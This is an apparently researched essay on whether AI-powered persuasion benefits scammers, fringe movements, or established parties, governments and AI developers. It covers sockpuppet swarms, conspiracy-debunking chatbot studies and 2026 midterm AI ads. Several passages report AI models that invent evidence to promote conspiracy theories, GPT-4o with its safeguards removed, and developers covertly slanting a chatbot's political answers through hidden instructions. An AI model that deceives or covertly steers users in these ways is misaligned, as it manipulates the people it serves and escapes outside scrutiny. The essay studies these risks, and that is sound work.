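
Many victims never report their losses, and estimates of the true total vary widely. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) cites a US government estimate of up to $195.9 billion for 2024, while Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) mentions estimates above $500 billion a year.

The evidence on how scammers use AI is more consistent. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria that mostly used ChatGPT to translate and write messages for scams they already ran. One scam centre also used it to assign desks and dormitories. According to Scripps News, Michael Flossman of OpenAI told reporters that the company had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities" across all the cases it disrupted. OpenAI has an interest in saying this, but people inside the compounds told Gressel and colleagues much the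 same.

### Chatbots that recognise scams

People also ask chatbots whether a message is a scam. OpenAI estimates that this happens millions of times a month on ChatGPT, and that people use it to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for fraud. That ratio doesn't measure harm, because a scammer can send one translated message to thousands of people, while a person who asks about a text usually protects only themselves. It also leaves out any scammers OpenAI hasn't detected.

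AI can give good advice about whether an email is a scam. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, to judge 381 emails. It identified 97% of the 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms about the 18 genuine ones. With so few genuine emails, its true rate of false alarms could have been as high as 15%, which would be a nuisance in a normal inbox.

Romance scams are harder to catch, because the early messages look like ordinary friendship. Gressel and colleagues tested three automatic content filters on 250 invented romance-scam conversations, and none of the filters correctly identified any of them. Victims could show the conversation to a chatbot, but they have little reason to while they trust the scammer.

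### Fraud and public opinion

Most fraud has no direct effect on public opinion, even when it uses the same methods as political campaigns. Losing $35 to a fake furniture seller doesn't change anyone's view of taxes or immigration. One network in OpenAI's report invited people into WhatsApp groups where several accounts chatted about their investments. The scammers had written the whole conversation, using these sockpuppets to fool only the few people they hoped to rob.

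Some people spread political falsehoods for money. During the 2016 American election, young people in the town of Veles, in what is now North Macedonia, ran more than a hundred websites about American politics. Many of the sites published false stories in favour of Donald Trump and earned advertising income from the clicks. Unlike governments that run fake news sites to change opinions, the owners in Veles got paid whether or not they changed anyone's mind.

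AI makes this business cheaper. Suppose advertisers pay $5 for every thousand views. An article that costs $10 to write needs 2,000 readers to break even, but an AI article that costs 5 cents needs only ten. Articles that almost nobody reads can then be profitable, so the number of AI content farms is a poor measure of their influence. Many tiny audiences could add up to a large one, but the income from Veles and its successors is only evidence that people clicked, and doesn't show whether anyone changed their vote.

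Impersonating public figures could have a wider effect. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) found an AI-generated story claiming that Martin Lewis, a well-known British personal finance expert, had been arrested for encouraging people to use a cryptocurrency trading platform. The paper describes scams with fake endorsements as widespread and growing. In 2025, the FBI warned about messages impersonating senior American officials.

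Fake videos of experts can reduce trust even among people who never fall for them. Suppose someone sees 95 genuine videos of an expert and 5 fakes, and can't tell which is which. It's reasonable to believe them all. If the number of fakes rises to 95, half the videos are fake, and it makes sense to doubt every one, including the expert's real warnings about scams.

It isn't clear that people have lost trust in genuine messages on a large scale. The British study documents fakes and the FBI counts complaints and losses, but neither measures trust. If trust does fall, elites wouldn't necessarily lose the most. People who doubt a video of Lewis can look for it on his own website or a major broadcaster's, but they may have no way to check a message from a campaigner they have never heard of.

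### Scammers and elites compared

Scammers have nearly caught up with elites in producing persuasive messages. They can use the same commercial chatbots, or open models if the companies ban them, and they no longer need staff who write good English or Spanish.

Distributing scam messages is harder than writing them. OpenAI notes that the malicious groups it investigates typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, which other companies can close, as WhatsApp did when it banned the fake investment groups. A government, by contrast, can get onto the evening news without buying an advertisement, and no platform can easily stop it.

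Scammers mostly gain trust by posing as a bank, a celebrity or a new friend, and lose it when the victim finds out. Brief trust is enough to take someone's money once, but a party that deceived its supporters in the same way would need their votes again a few years later.

The scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied have managers, training and personnel departments, so the largest gains from AI may go to crime syndicates rather than to lone swindlers. But these syndicates organise people to collect and launder money, and their victims don't join anything or vote together. A syndicate could rent its workers and fake accounts to a political campaign, but it would then be spreading the campaign's opinions, and the campaign would need enough money to hire it.

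## What AI has done for fringe movements

Unlike a scam artist, a fringe movement needs supporters who stay, and it usually has a few. People who join an unpopular cause tend to care deeply about it and seldom run out of arguments for it. However, few outsiders read what they publish, and reporters and officials don't treat them as respectable. Their numbers also look small, because 200 people scattered across a country rarely appear in the same place.

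AI can write, translate and illustrate a movement's material, but it doesn't provide an audience. Father Coughlin and the conservative broadcasters of the 1960s reached millions of people only while radio stations were willing to carry them. AI can't make a movement respectable either, though it can make one look bigger than it is.

### The supersharers of 2020

Before generative AI, a small number of committed people could already reach a large audience without writing much. In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) studied 664,391 registered American voters who used Twitter around the 2020 presidential election. In this group, 2,107 people, or 0.3%, posted 80% of the group's links to websites that pose as news outlets but lack the usual checks on accuracy.

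These "supersharers" had an average age of 58, and 59% were women. On average they posted about 16 links to political news a day, nearly three of them to fake news sites. Three-quarters of their tweets were retweets, and the researchers estimate that at most about 7% of the supersharers were bots. Most seem to have retweeted by hand, so an AI writing tool would have saved them little work.

About 5.2% of the registered voters on Twitter followed at least one supersharer. Among the 10% of voters who saw the most fake news, 22% did. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues roughly estimate that the Biden and Trump campaigns would have had to spend $20 million on digital advertising to reach as many people.

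The study didn't measure whether the links changed anyone's mind, and many followers probably agreed with the supersharers already. The supersharers weren't strictly a fringe movement, since nothing in the study shows that they were organised, and 64% were registered Republicans. But they had a place in the feeds of people who had chosen to follow them, which is something most fringe groups want.

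### What extremists and radical parties make with AI

Researchers have found extremists using AI for most kinds of propaganda. Dean (2025), in *AI or Aryan Ideals?*, describes white supremacists as early adopters. Sibley and Bowes, writing for the extremism research network VOX-Pol, report that the British extreme right makes images and videos with tools such as Grok.

AI also helps these groups publish in several languages. According to National Technology News' *Extremists could exploit GenAI to 'increase' engagement with propaganda*, Milo Comerford of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, said that AI often gives groups such as ISIS more idiomatic translations than Google Translate does. The Guardian's *Extremists Are Using AI Voice Cloning to Enhance Propaganda, Experts Warn* (2025) reports that groups from neo-Nazis to ISIS clone voices to spread their speeches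 in other languages. A movement with no Spanish speakers can now publish in Spanish, which it might never have managed before.

The best-documented case is the German far right. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Generative AI and the German Far Right* found that its supporters use AI to depict scenes they may have no real pictures of, such as crimes by migrants. They also use it to make memes and songs that give followers a sense of belonging. These songs may do more to keep existing supporters than to win new ones, but keeping them is useful to a movement that depends on commitment.

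The far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) used synthetic images on Instagram significantly more than other parties did before the 2025 federal election, according to *A new face of political advertising?*. Most of the images looked like photographs, and many had no clear label. The European Digital Media Observatory describes similar material from other countries in *How the European far right is using AI-generated content to engage voters*. The AfD is a borderline case of a fringe movement, because it already had seats in parliament and regular press coverage.

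Finding out how many people this material reached is much harder, and finding out how it affected them is harder still. Before the 2024 European elections, the AfD politician Maximilian Krah got more than 1.3 million views on TikTok for 28 videos with AI-generated thumbnails, according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Generated Aesthetics and the Politics of the German Far-Right* (2025). That is an average of about 46,000 views per video. Some people would have watched the videos even with ordinary thumbnails, so the total doesn't show how many views the AI-generated thumbnails added.

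The AfD was also good at getting attention in ways that don't depend on AI. The University of Copenhagen's *AfD dominated TikTok in the German election* reports that, in a study of about 48,000 TikTok videos from the 2025 campaign, the AfD was the most visible party in hashtags every day.

Democracy Reporting International's *The AfD on Facebook* names AI-generated propaganda as one reason the AfD doubled its share of the vote in 2025. It analysed more than 53,000 posts from over 950 accounts linked to the party, but posts can't show how people would have voted without them. The AI images also appeared alongside ordinary posts about crisis and national decline, so even if the campaign clearly affected the vote, it would be hard to attribute that effect to AI.

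*Party Equalization or Normalization Through Visual Generative AI* (2026) examined whether AI images help minor parties catch up with major ones or reinforce the major parties' lead, an old question about party websites. It found nearly 1,000 AI images and videos from about 400 accounts in the last four weeks of the campaign, or two to three per account. Across 37 parties, it found some evidence of both effects. With so few items per account, AI imagery was probably too small a part of the campaign to have much of either effect.

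### Faking popularity

Using AI to fake popularity helps small groups more than most other uses of AI do. Suppose 300 people comment online about a town's plan to add fluoride to its water, and nine of them, or 3%, oppose it. If the opponents add 200 convincing fake accounts, they appear to be 209 of 500 commenters, or 42%. If supporters added the accounts instead, their apparent share would rise only from 97% to 98%.

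People who see 42% opposition may conclude that the town is divided, and those with private doubts about the plan may then speak up.

*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, which 22 researchers published in *Science* in January 2026, describes how swarms of AI-run accounts could join many different communities and make the same opinion appear popular in all of them. The accounts in a swarm work towards a shared goal with little human supervision. Each keeps its own identity and memory and adjusts what it posts as people react.

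AI-generated fakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and language models have changed people's beliefs in experiments. AI swarms that operate in a community for months and slowly change its norms are still a forecast. The article calls the harms it describes "conditional claims" that depend on factors such as how platforms rank posts.

The best-studied earlier operation, run by Russia's Internet Research Agency on Twitter in 2016, gives some reason for doubt. Researchers found that 1% of users saw 70% of its posts, and they detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The swarm article partly attributes these results to the limits of human staff, which AI could remove. But more accounts wouldn't necessarily have reached the other 99% of users.

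Iman Atta, director of Tell MAMA, which monitors anti-Muslim incidents in Britain, said that AI is already letting small extremist networks "appear larger, more credible and more threatening than they are", according to Eastern Eye's *AI amplifies anti-Muslim hate*. This is her judgement rather than a measurement of what the public believes. Atta also said that actors based in Russia were driving the activity. If they work for the Russian government, the growth of these fringe networks is partly a result of elite influence.

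Fringe groups could also lose from an abundance of fake accounts. In the fluoride example, supporters of the plan could create 2,000 fakes of their own, which would reduce the opponents' apparent share to about 8%. The swarm article points out that people and ranking systems might respond to the fakes by relying on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. That would favor politicians and celebrities over a new movement, which has none of these. The movement's real members might also struggle to convince anyone that they aren't fake.

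### Real supporters, AI-written posts

A movement with real members can use AI to write posts for them instead of inventing supporters. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, call this "cyborg propaganda". An organiser uses an app to send an instruction such as "oppose the new tax bill". AI turns it into a different message for each supporter, based on that person's background and usual writing style, and the supporter posts it under their own name. The posters are real people, but readers would be wrong to think that each one decided independently what to say.

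Several parts of this already exist. An app called Act.IL organised volunteers to spread political messages until 2022. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe a system that profiles political targets and generates content about them, with campaigns aimed at Hong Kong's protest movement and Taiwan's 2024 election. LogiVote, the closest match, writes a unique comment for each user to post. Its confirmed clients are in Israel, Georgia and Portugal, and it markets itself to mainstream campaigners of various parties. Most of the known customers are therefore not fringe movements.

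Kunst and colleagues take seriously the idea that such apps could help weak groups. Local activists who oppose a company's project might each go unnoticed online, and an app could let them pool their efforts as workers do in a trade union. It could also help people who hold an opinion but struggle to put it into words. For this to be fair, they argue, poor groups would need access on about the same terms as rich ones, members would need to know who was giving the instructions and be able to change the text, and the organiser would have to be publicly accountable. Kunst and colleagues find that the commercial products meet none of these conditions.

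A more basic problem for small movements is that this method needs people. If the fluoride opponents have 200 members in the town and get 60 of them to comment, their share of the discussion rises from 3% to 17%. If a large party then gets 600 of its members to comment in favour, the opponents' share falls back to 6%. AI saves both sides the work of writing, but the party has more members to ask. Fake accounts don't require members, so they should appeal more to a tiny group, while cyborg propaganda should suit a large organisation with a reputation to protect.

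Kunst and colleagues do not claim that any such campaign has changed public opinion. Their case for regulating the apps rests on the risk.

### Chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories

AI can also take supporters away from a fringe cause. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons. The conversations reduced belief by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Belief in other conspiracy theories fell too.

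In 2026, Science published an expression of concern about the study because the researchers had found errors in their public dataset and inconsistencies in how they screened participants. They released corrected data on 2,044 believers in September, and the reduction was still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

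The same three researchers have since tried to find out why it works. In *Just the Facts* (2026), they ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans, removing one feature of the conversation at a time. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, and most started at around 80. In the second experiment, a normal conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points for a chat about an unrelated subject. A single message from the AI, with no discussion, lowered it by 11.8 points.

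The AI was about as persuasive when its replies were shorter or when people were told in advance that it would try to change their minds. Only barring it from using evidence or reasoning made a large difference. Belief then fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the ordinary version of the same experiment. This suggests that people respond to the facts rather than to the experience of chatting with an AI.

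Even among the quarter of participants whose friends and family most shared the theory, belief fell by 7.3 points more than in the control group. Most people didn't abandon their theory, though. Of those who began by thinking it more likely true than false, 23% ended up thinking it more likely false.

Similar experiments have weakened beliefs that are more political. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) reduced belief in fraud in the 2020 election among 1,802 Republicans who had endorsed such claims. An experiment supported by the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, durably reduced antisemitic conspiracy beliefs, according to *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*.

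The effect is smaller just after a major event, when little is known. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments run within days of the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Conversations with the AI reduced belief by about 7 points in both cases, more than a list of the known facts did. After the Trump shooting, the AI had less evidence to offer, so it more often urged people to be cautious until more was known.

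Two months after the first experiment, participants who had talked to the debunking AI were less likely to suspect a cover-up of a second assassination attempt on Trump. The conversations in the Kirk experiment did not clearly change beliefs about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan, but they slightly reduced general conspiracy beliefs a month later.

### Chatbots that argue for them

The same technology can spread conspiracy theories. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Kellin Pelrine and colleagues recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. They told AI models to argue for or against it, and in most cases allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

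| Model | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to be accurate | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

The truth had no consistent advantage when the models could lie. In the GPT-4o experiments, participants even rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than those against them. Instructing the model to be accurate made a big difference, partly because it then sometimes argued against the theory. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, and people who talked to it became 14 points less convinced of them, even when it was instructed to argue for them. However, a fringe group could instead use a model like GPT-4o, which was persuasive with its safeguards removed.

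Corrections worked well. In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims lowered belief to about 6 points below where it had started. But the researchers arranged that conversation, and a movement running its own chatbot would have no reason to arrange a correction.

People were also less willing to spread conspiracy theories than to believe them. In the last experiment, participants wrote a post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for it, that proportion rose by only about 9 points, which could be due to chance. The posts were imaginary, but if people behave the same way online, the converts a movement wins with a chatbot may keep quiet and add little to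 its visible numbers.

### Whether majority views gain more

If both sides reached the same number of people with equally persuasive chatbots, the fringe side would gain followers, because it has more people left to convert. Suppose 5% of the public believes a theory, and a conversation changes the minds of 10% of those who disagree with the chatbot. In 1,000 conversations with random people, a chatbot arguing against the theory would talk to 50 believers and persuade 5, while one arguing for it would talk to 950 non-believers and persuade 95. The side arguing against the theory would need 19 times as many conversations to keep belief at 5%.

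In practice, non-believers are probably harder to persuade than this, since the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories recruited undecided people. A fringe group would also have to attract people to its own chatbot, whereas hundreds of millions already use commercial chatbots, which will usually dispute a false theory if someone asks about it. Unless a major developer took the fringe group's side, chatbots could easily defend the majority view in far more than 19 times as many conversations as the fringe view.

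But committed believers may never ask a chatbot about their beliefs. The participants in these experiments were taking paid online surveys, whereas someone who distrusts official sources can avoid the subject or choose a chatbot that agrees with them. People who are still unsure are the most likely to ask, so commercial chatbots may do more to limit a movement's recruitment than to take away its existing members.

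Views with good evidence also have the advantage, even when most people don't hold them. Suppose residents suspect a chemical company and local officials of hiding pollution. Their suspicion is a conspiracy theory until someone proves it, but if they have test results, AI can help them present a strong case. If they don't have results yet, a chatbot may talk their neighbours out of a suspicion that later turns out to be right. The Trump experiment shows that this could happen, because the AI reduced belief in a plot when almost nobody knew anything about the gunman's motives.

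## How parties, companies, governments and AI developers use AI persuasion

Established organisations need to fake popularity less than fringe movements do, because most of them already have an audience. A party can buy airtime, a government can call a press conference, and AI developers can reach the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots every week. It is fairly easy to find out how much these organisations use AI, but much harder to tell whether it has made them more persuasive.

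### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Deck (2026) reports that political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024 election cycle. That would put the 2024 total at about $60,000, so some of the growth may come from more careful counting.

The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) gives an earlier count and describes the method behind it. The project had found 33 AI ads worth about $20 million by May, and 164 worth just under $80 million by early September. Republican candidates and groups that support them accounted for 83% of the September total, and the Democratic side for 14%. Tadepalli puts the final Republican share of spending at about 90%.

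The 164 ads cost an average of nearly $490,000 each to show, however cheap they were to make. Political advertisers had spent almost $3 billion by 9 August, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026), so the $80 million spent showing these ads was less than 3% of the total.

The Wesleyan researchers find AI ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing. This probably works best for conspicuous ads with big budgets, so they may have missed many cheap ads by little-known candidates. They may also have missed ads from both parties that used AI only for a voice or a background. Federal law doesn't require a disclaimer, and 78% of the spending they found went to ads without one. Rogelberg (2026) similarly reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that over 70% of AI campaign videos had no disclosure.

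PolitiFact describes six AI-generated ads that a group called Citizens for Sanity posted over several days to attack James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, who won. In one, a lifelike Talarico calls Jesus "a radical feminist" while a woman hurries three children past.

Before the election, political strategists and experts said that AI ads appeared to be effective (The Express Tribune, 2026). *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists said after the election that campaigns were still learning how to use the ads. Neither opinion is strong evidence, because strategists are trying to sell their services before an election and, if they lose, have to explain the defeat afterwards.

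### What the polls show about the ads

Tadepalli has a better argument that the ads failed. If they had changed many minds, there should have been a late swing to the Republicans, and the polls would have missed part of it. Republicans should therefore have done better than their polls, but they did worse. Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, compared final polling averages with the votes counted by the day after the election:

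| Race | Final polling average | Early result | Polling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, Senate | Democrat by 2.6 | Democrat by 12.1 | 9.5 points |
| Texas, governor | Republican by 2.3 | Democrat by 7.1 | 9.4 points |
| Georgia, Senate | Democrat by 8.6 | Democrat by 18.0 | 9.4 points |
| North Carolina, Senate | Democrat by 11.0 | Democrat by 19.6 | 8.6 points |
| South Carolina, Senate | Republican by 2.6 | Democrat by 4.4 | 7.0 points |
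| Iowa, Senate | tied | Democrat by 4.1 | 4.1 points |

Stevenson was looking for large errors, so these races aren't typical. Democrats beat their polls by an average of 3.5 points across all the contests where counting was nearly finished, according to *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026).

These errors are weak evidence about AI, partly because campaigns had already spent at least $137 million of the $187 million on ads by 21 October. Someone who changed their mind after seeing an ad in September would have told a pollster their new preference in October. The ad would then have moved the poll and the result by the same amount, without adding to the gap between them.

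Morris also thinks most of the error came from pollsters' guesses about who would vote. In Morris's own September and October polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the final margin of about 14. These people had voted for Kamala Harris over Donald Trump in 2024 by about the same margin as the people who turned out in 2026. So the pollsters seem to have reached the right people but given too much weight to some who did not vote.

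If Morris is right, there may have been no late swing to explain. The small remaining differences point slightly towards the Republicans. In Morris's last poll, 9% of Trump voters who were sure to vote planned to back a Democrat for the House, while a large survey of actual voters found that 7% did. That gap is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that the ads worked, but a small effect could easily go undetected. Morris's test also can't rule out that Trump voters who switched sides were less willing to answer polls.

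AI ads could also have affected turnout. The Washington Post, quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026), reported that Democrats mostly avoided AI ads and tried to use the Republican ones as proof that Republicans couldn't be trusted. If that made Democratic voters angrier and more likely to vote, the ads hurt Republicans. The ads may also have won over some voters and angered about as many others.

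Comparing polls with results also can't separate the effect of AI ads from that of ordinary advertising. The release summaries on the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026) page show that $267 million of Senate advertising supported Republicans between 28 September and 11 October, while $196 million supported Democrats. In late October, Republican spending fell considerably in Georgia and North Carolina, two of the states where the polls were furthest from the results. Republicans may have cut their spending there because they expected to lose, but running fewer ads could also have lost them votes.

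Even without these problems, a modest effect would be hard to detect in a single election. Suppose AI ads had persuaded 1% of voters to switch from the Democrat to the Republican. Republicans would still have lost badly, and the margin would have changed by two points, which is less than the average polling error of about 2.8 points since 1998.

The useful comparison for a campaign is between an AI ad and the ordinary ad it would otherwise run. It could test the two by showing each to a separate random group of voters and surveying them afterwards. If about half of the voters support the candidate, the campaign would need around 40,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point. A national party could afford a test that large, but a candidate with a $20,000 budget couldn't.

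### AI for research and text messages

Campaigns also used AI in ways that voters never saw. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republican strategists used it to simulate how voters would react to events such as the Iran war, and to track public opinion across millions of social media sites. Democratic operatives were slower to adopt it, and many worried about privacy and their own jobs. Any benefit from this research would show up in ordinary-looking speeches and ads, so the $187 million doesn't measure it.

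AI text messages are closer to the conversations that persuade people so well in experiments. A campaign gives a chatbot approved material and instructions, and the chatbot can hold thousands of conversations a day. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, decided to use one despite being "personally pretty against AI". Parsi wanted to talk with more voters than the campaign's staff and volunteers could reach.

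The levelling argument is about candidates like this one. But in the campaign that reported its results, only 1.7% of the voters it texted replied, and 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, according to Tadepalli. At those rates, a campaign that texted 100,000 people would get 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long exchanges. The immigration chatbot that Chen and colleagues tested still had an effect of about 5 percentage points a month later. If all 1,700 conversations were as effective, the campaign would gain about 85 supporters.

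A gain of 85 votes could decide a very close race and might help a campaign with few volunteers, but it would do little for a challenger who is twenty points behind. The chatbots also record what voters care about, which is useful to a candidate who can't afford polling, although people who answer a chatbot's text may not share other voters' concerns.

### Corporate campaigns and fake supporters

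A company often wants to influence a few officials on a subject that most people ignore. It may not need to win over the public if it can convince those officials that the public already agrees with it.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of sockpuppet accounts posting against American controls on chip exports and arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell to China. Tadepalli, who describes the finding, doesn't say who ran the accounts. Nvidia would benefit from looser controls, but that doesn't show it paid for the campaign, and its Chinese customers and other chip sellers would benefit too.

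Posts from unknown accounts probably change few people's minds about export controls. But an official's assistant who searches for reactions to a new rule might see fifty hostile posts and conclude that the rule is unpopular, even if nobody else has read the posts. Nobody has shown that these accounts influenced any official.

A public consultation is an even better target, because officials must consider the comments they receive. Suppose 400 people comment on a proposed rule and 300 support it. A company that opposes the rule could use AI to submit 5,000 objections, each with its own wording and personal story, and support would appear to fall from 75% to about 6%. Officials would also find these objections harder to dismiss than the crude automated comments in the net neutrality dispute.

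The company gains much less if officials read comments for evidence instead of counting them, because five thousand versions of the same objection contain no more evidence than one. However, a trade association with engineers and economists can usually supply better evidence than a tenants' association, so this defence against fake supporters also favours organisations with expert staff.

A company can also reach the public through a name that people already trust. Billy Penn, a Philadelphia news site, has been investigating whether AI runs several local news websites in the area. In an extract published by Deck, it reports that the author pages of at least three journalists on one site listed stories they hadn't written. There's no sign that these sites were trying to influence opinion, but readers of a familiar local paper may believe a slanted article that they would ignore from an unknown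 account.

### Governments and the Breakout Scale

A government is an elite at home, where it may control broadcasters and schools. When it tries to influence people abroad, it can resemble a fringe movement, because it has no regular access to the news there and many people distrust anything it publishes under its own name.

*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes how governments have used Anthropic's Claude for both kinds of work, citing the company's September 2026 threat report. Propagandists working for the Iranian state used it to help write a doctrine for influencing people and to prepare for the funeral of the country's Supreme Leader. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, used it to produce articles in bulk.

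The Iranian case is unusual because the AI helped with organisation. Most discussion of AI propaganda is about posts and articles, but a doctrine sets out which audiences staff should target and how they should divide the work. A state funeral is also a form of persuasion, and a government that broadcasts it on its own television channels already has an audience.

Anthropic could report these cases because it can investigate how people use its model. A government that runs an open model on its own computers leaves no record of that use with an American company. The published cases may therefore overrepresent careless operators relative to skilled ones.

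Investigators often judge foreign campaigns by how far they spread, using the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo devised in 2020:

| Category | How far the campaign has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading beyond one community on each |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
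| 4 | Outside social media, for example in mainstream news |
| 5 | Celebrities or other very prominent people repeat it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or to calls for violence |

None of the five operations in OpenAI's 2024 report scored above 2 on the scale, but they used much weaker models than people have now. Still, better writing alone doesn't raise a campaign's score, because the campaign has to attract people outside the group where it began. In October 2026, DiResta still considered it an open question whether AI-assisted foreign campaigns influence public opinion, even though AI can help them publish more and better material.

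The scale measures how far a post spreads, not whether it persuades people. A post that 40,000 people read in one Facebook group is in category 1, while a post with 300 readers reaches category 4 if one of them is a journalist who repeats it in a national newspaper. The first post might change more minds, particularly if the group is the government's real target, such as a community of exiles.

Investigators can also rate only the campaigns they find, so one that persuaded people without anyone suspecting a foreign government would have no rating. But reaching a very large audience through fake accounts makes it more likely that somebody will notice them, so the lack of ratings isn't a good reason to assume that such campaigns are common.

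Governments have simpler ways to reach their own citizens, such as buying ads. The American government spent $3.5 million on ads praising the Trump administration, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. A government that controlled AI companies could go further by influencing what chatbots tell people. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* describes this as one of the larger likely effects of AI.

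A government might not even need to give AI companies orders. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. Suppose state outlets publish 90% of the news in a certain language because the government has closed most of the others. A model trained on all of that news will learn mostly the government's version of events. A foreign developer's chatbot could then repeat that version to people who ask in that language, although nobody at the company intended it to. Developers can reduce the problem by removing repeated articles or giving more weight to independent outlets, but they first have to notice it, and few of their staff may read the language.

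### How developers can steer a chatbot

A developer can influence what its chatbot tells people about politics through post-training as well as through its choice of training text. In post-training, people or automated graders score the model's answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the graders prefer answers about taxes that begin with the costs, the model will learn to answer that way. This can happen without a written rule that mentions taxes, so an outsider would find it hard to prove that anyone had planned it.

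Developers also write instructions that a chatbot receives before every conversation and that users usually can't see. These are much easier to change than the training. Someone can add a sentence in a few minutes, and it will affect everyone who uses the chatbot from then on. In Kunievsky's model, elites pay more for every extra point of public support, but a new instruction costs a developer almost nothing.

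xAI's Grok is the best-known example. When Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations in May 2025, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. That July, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and within days Grok was posting praise of Hitler. xAI removed the instruction and apologised. Both changes were so clumsy that users noticed almost at once. They show how easily a developer, or one person with access to the instructions, can change a chatbot's political behaviour, but they don't show that anyone can do it on a large scale without getting caught.

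AI developers have a great advantage because people come to their chatbots with questions. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and 0.51% of them concern elections or voting, the share that Velez and colleagues report for American conversations with Claude. That would be 510,000 political conversations a day. If 1.7% of people reply to a campaign's texts, the campaign would have to text 30 million people a day to start as many.

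Experiments by Velez and colleagues suggest that a developer would probably be more persuasive if it slanted its answers to these questions than if it slipped opinions into unrelated conversations. But to test slanted answers, they paid people to discuss social media, a topic most companies and politicians weren't campaigning on. A slanted answer about a famous candidate would probably change fewer minds.

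Developers also decide what other people can use their models to do. GPT-5.2, for example, usually refuses to promote conspiracy theories. A campaign that builds its texting system on a commercial model has to accept the developer's rules, much as politicians on Twitter had to accept the platform's. If every developer banned political persuasion, a party with technical staff could switch to an open model, but a tenants' association that relies on an ordinary chatbot might lose its help with writing.

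AI companies also spend money on politics in the traditional way. In the 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York City, AI and technology groups spent more than $29 million for and against Alex Bores, who had co-sponsored a state law that requires AI companies to report safety incidents, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). If companies could quietly swing voters through their chatbots, they would have less reason to spend money on campaigns, although they could do both.

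### Open models and competition between developers

Open-weight models, which people can download and retrain, make it hard for developers to stop anyone from producing persuasive messages. They do much less to limit a developer's influence over its own users. Someone who asks a company's popular chatbot about a referendum gets that company's answer, even if open models would answer differently. Most people will never install an open model, and those who do may still get whatever slant its makers trained into it. A newspaper or charity could offer a chatbot based on an open model, but it would have to attract users.

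Competition between popular chatbots is a better protection, provided they disagree. Suppose one chatbot has 60% of a country's users and another has 40%, and each can persuade 1% of its users to change sides on a tax. If they argue for opposite sides, the larger company's side gains 0.6% of all users and loses 0.4%, for a net gain of 0.2%. If they argue for the same side, that side gains 1%.

The AI industry's money went to both sides in the Bores primary, which suggests that developers disagree about AI regulation, the subject on which they might seem most likely to agree.

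Rivals, journalists and researchers can also look for bias by asking several chatbots the same questions and comparing the answers. This works well when a company gives its chatbot the same instructions for every user. It would be harder to catch a chatbot that slanted its answers only for undecided voters in three closely contested states, because a tester would have to seem like one of those voters to get the slanted answers.
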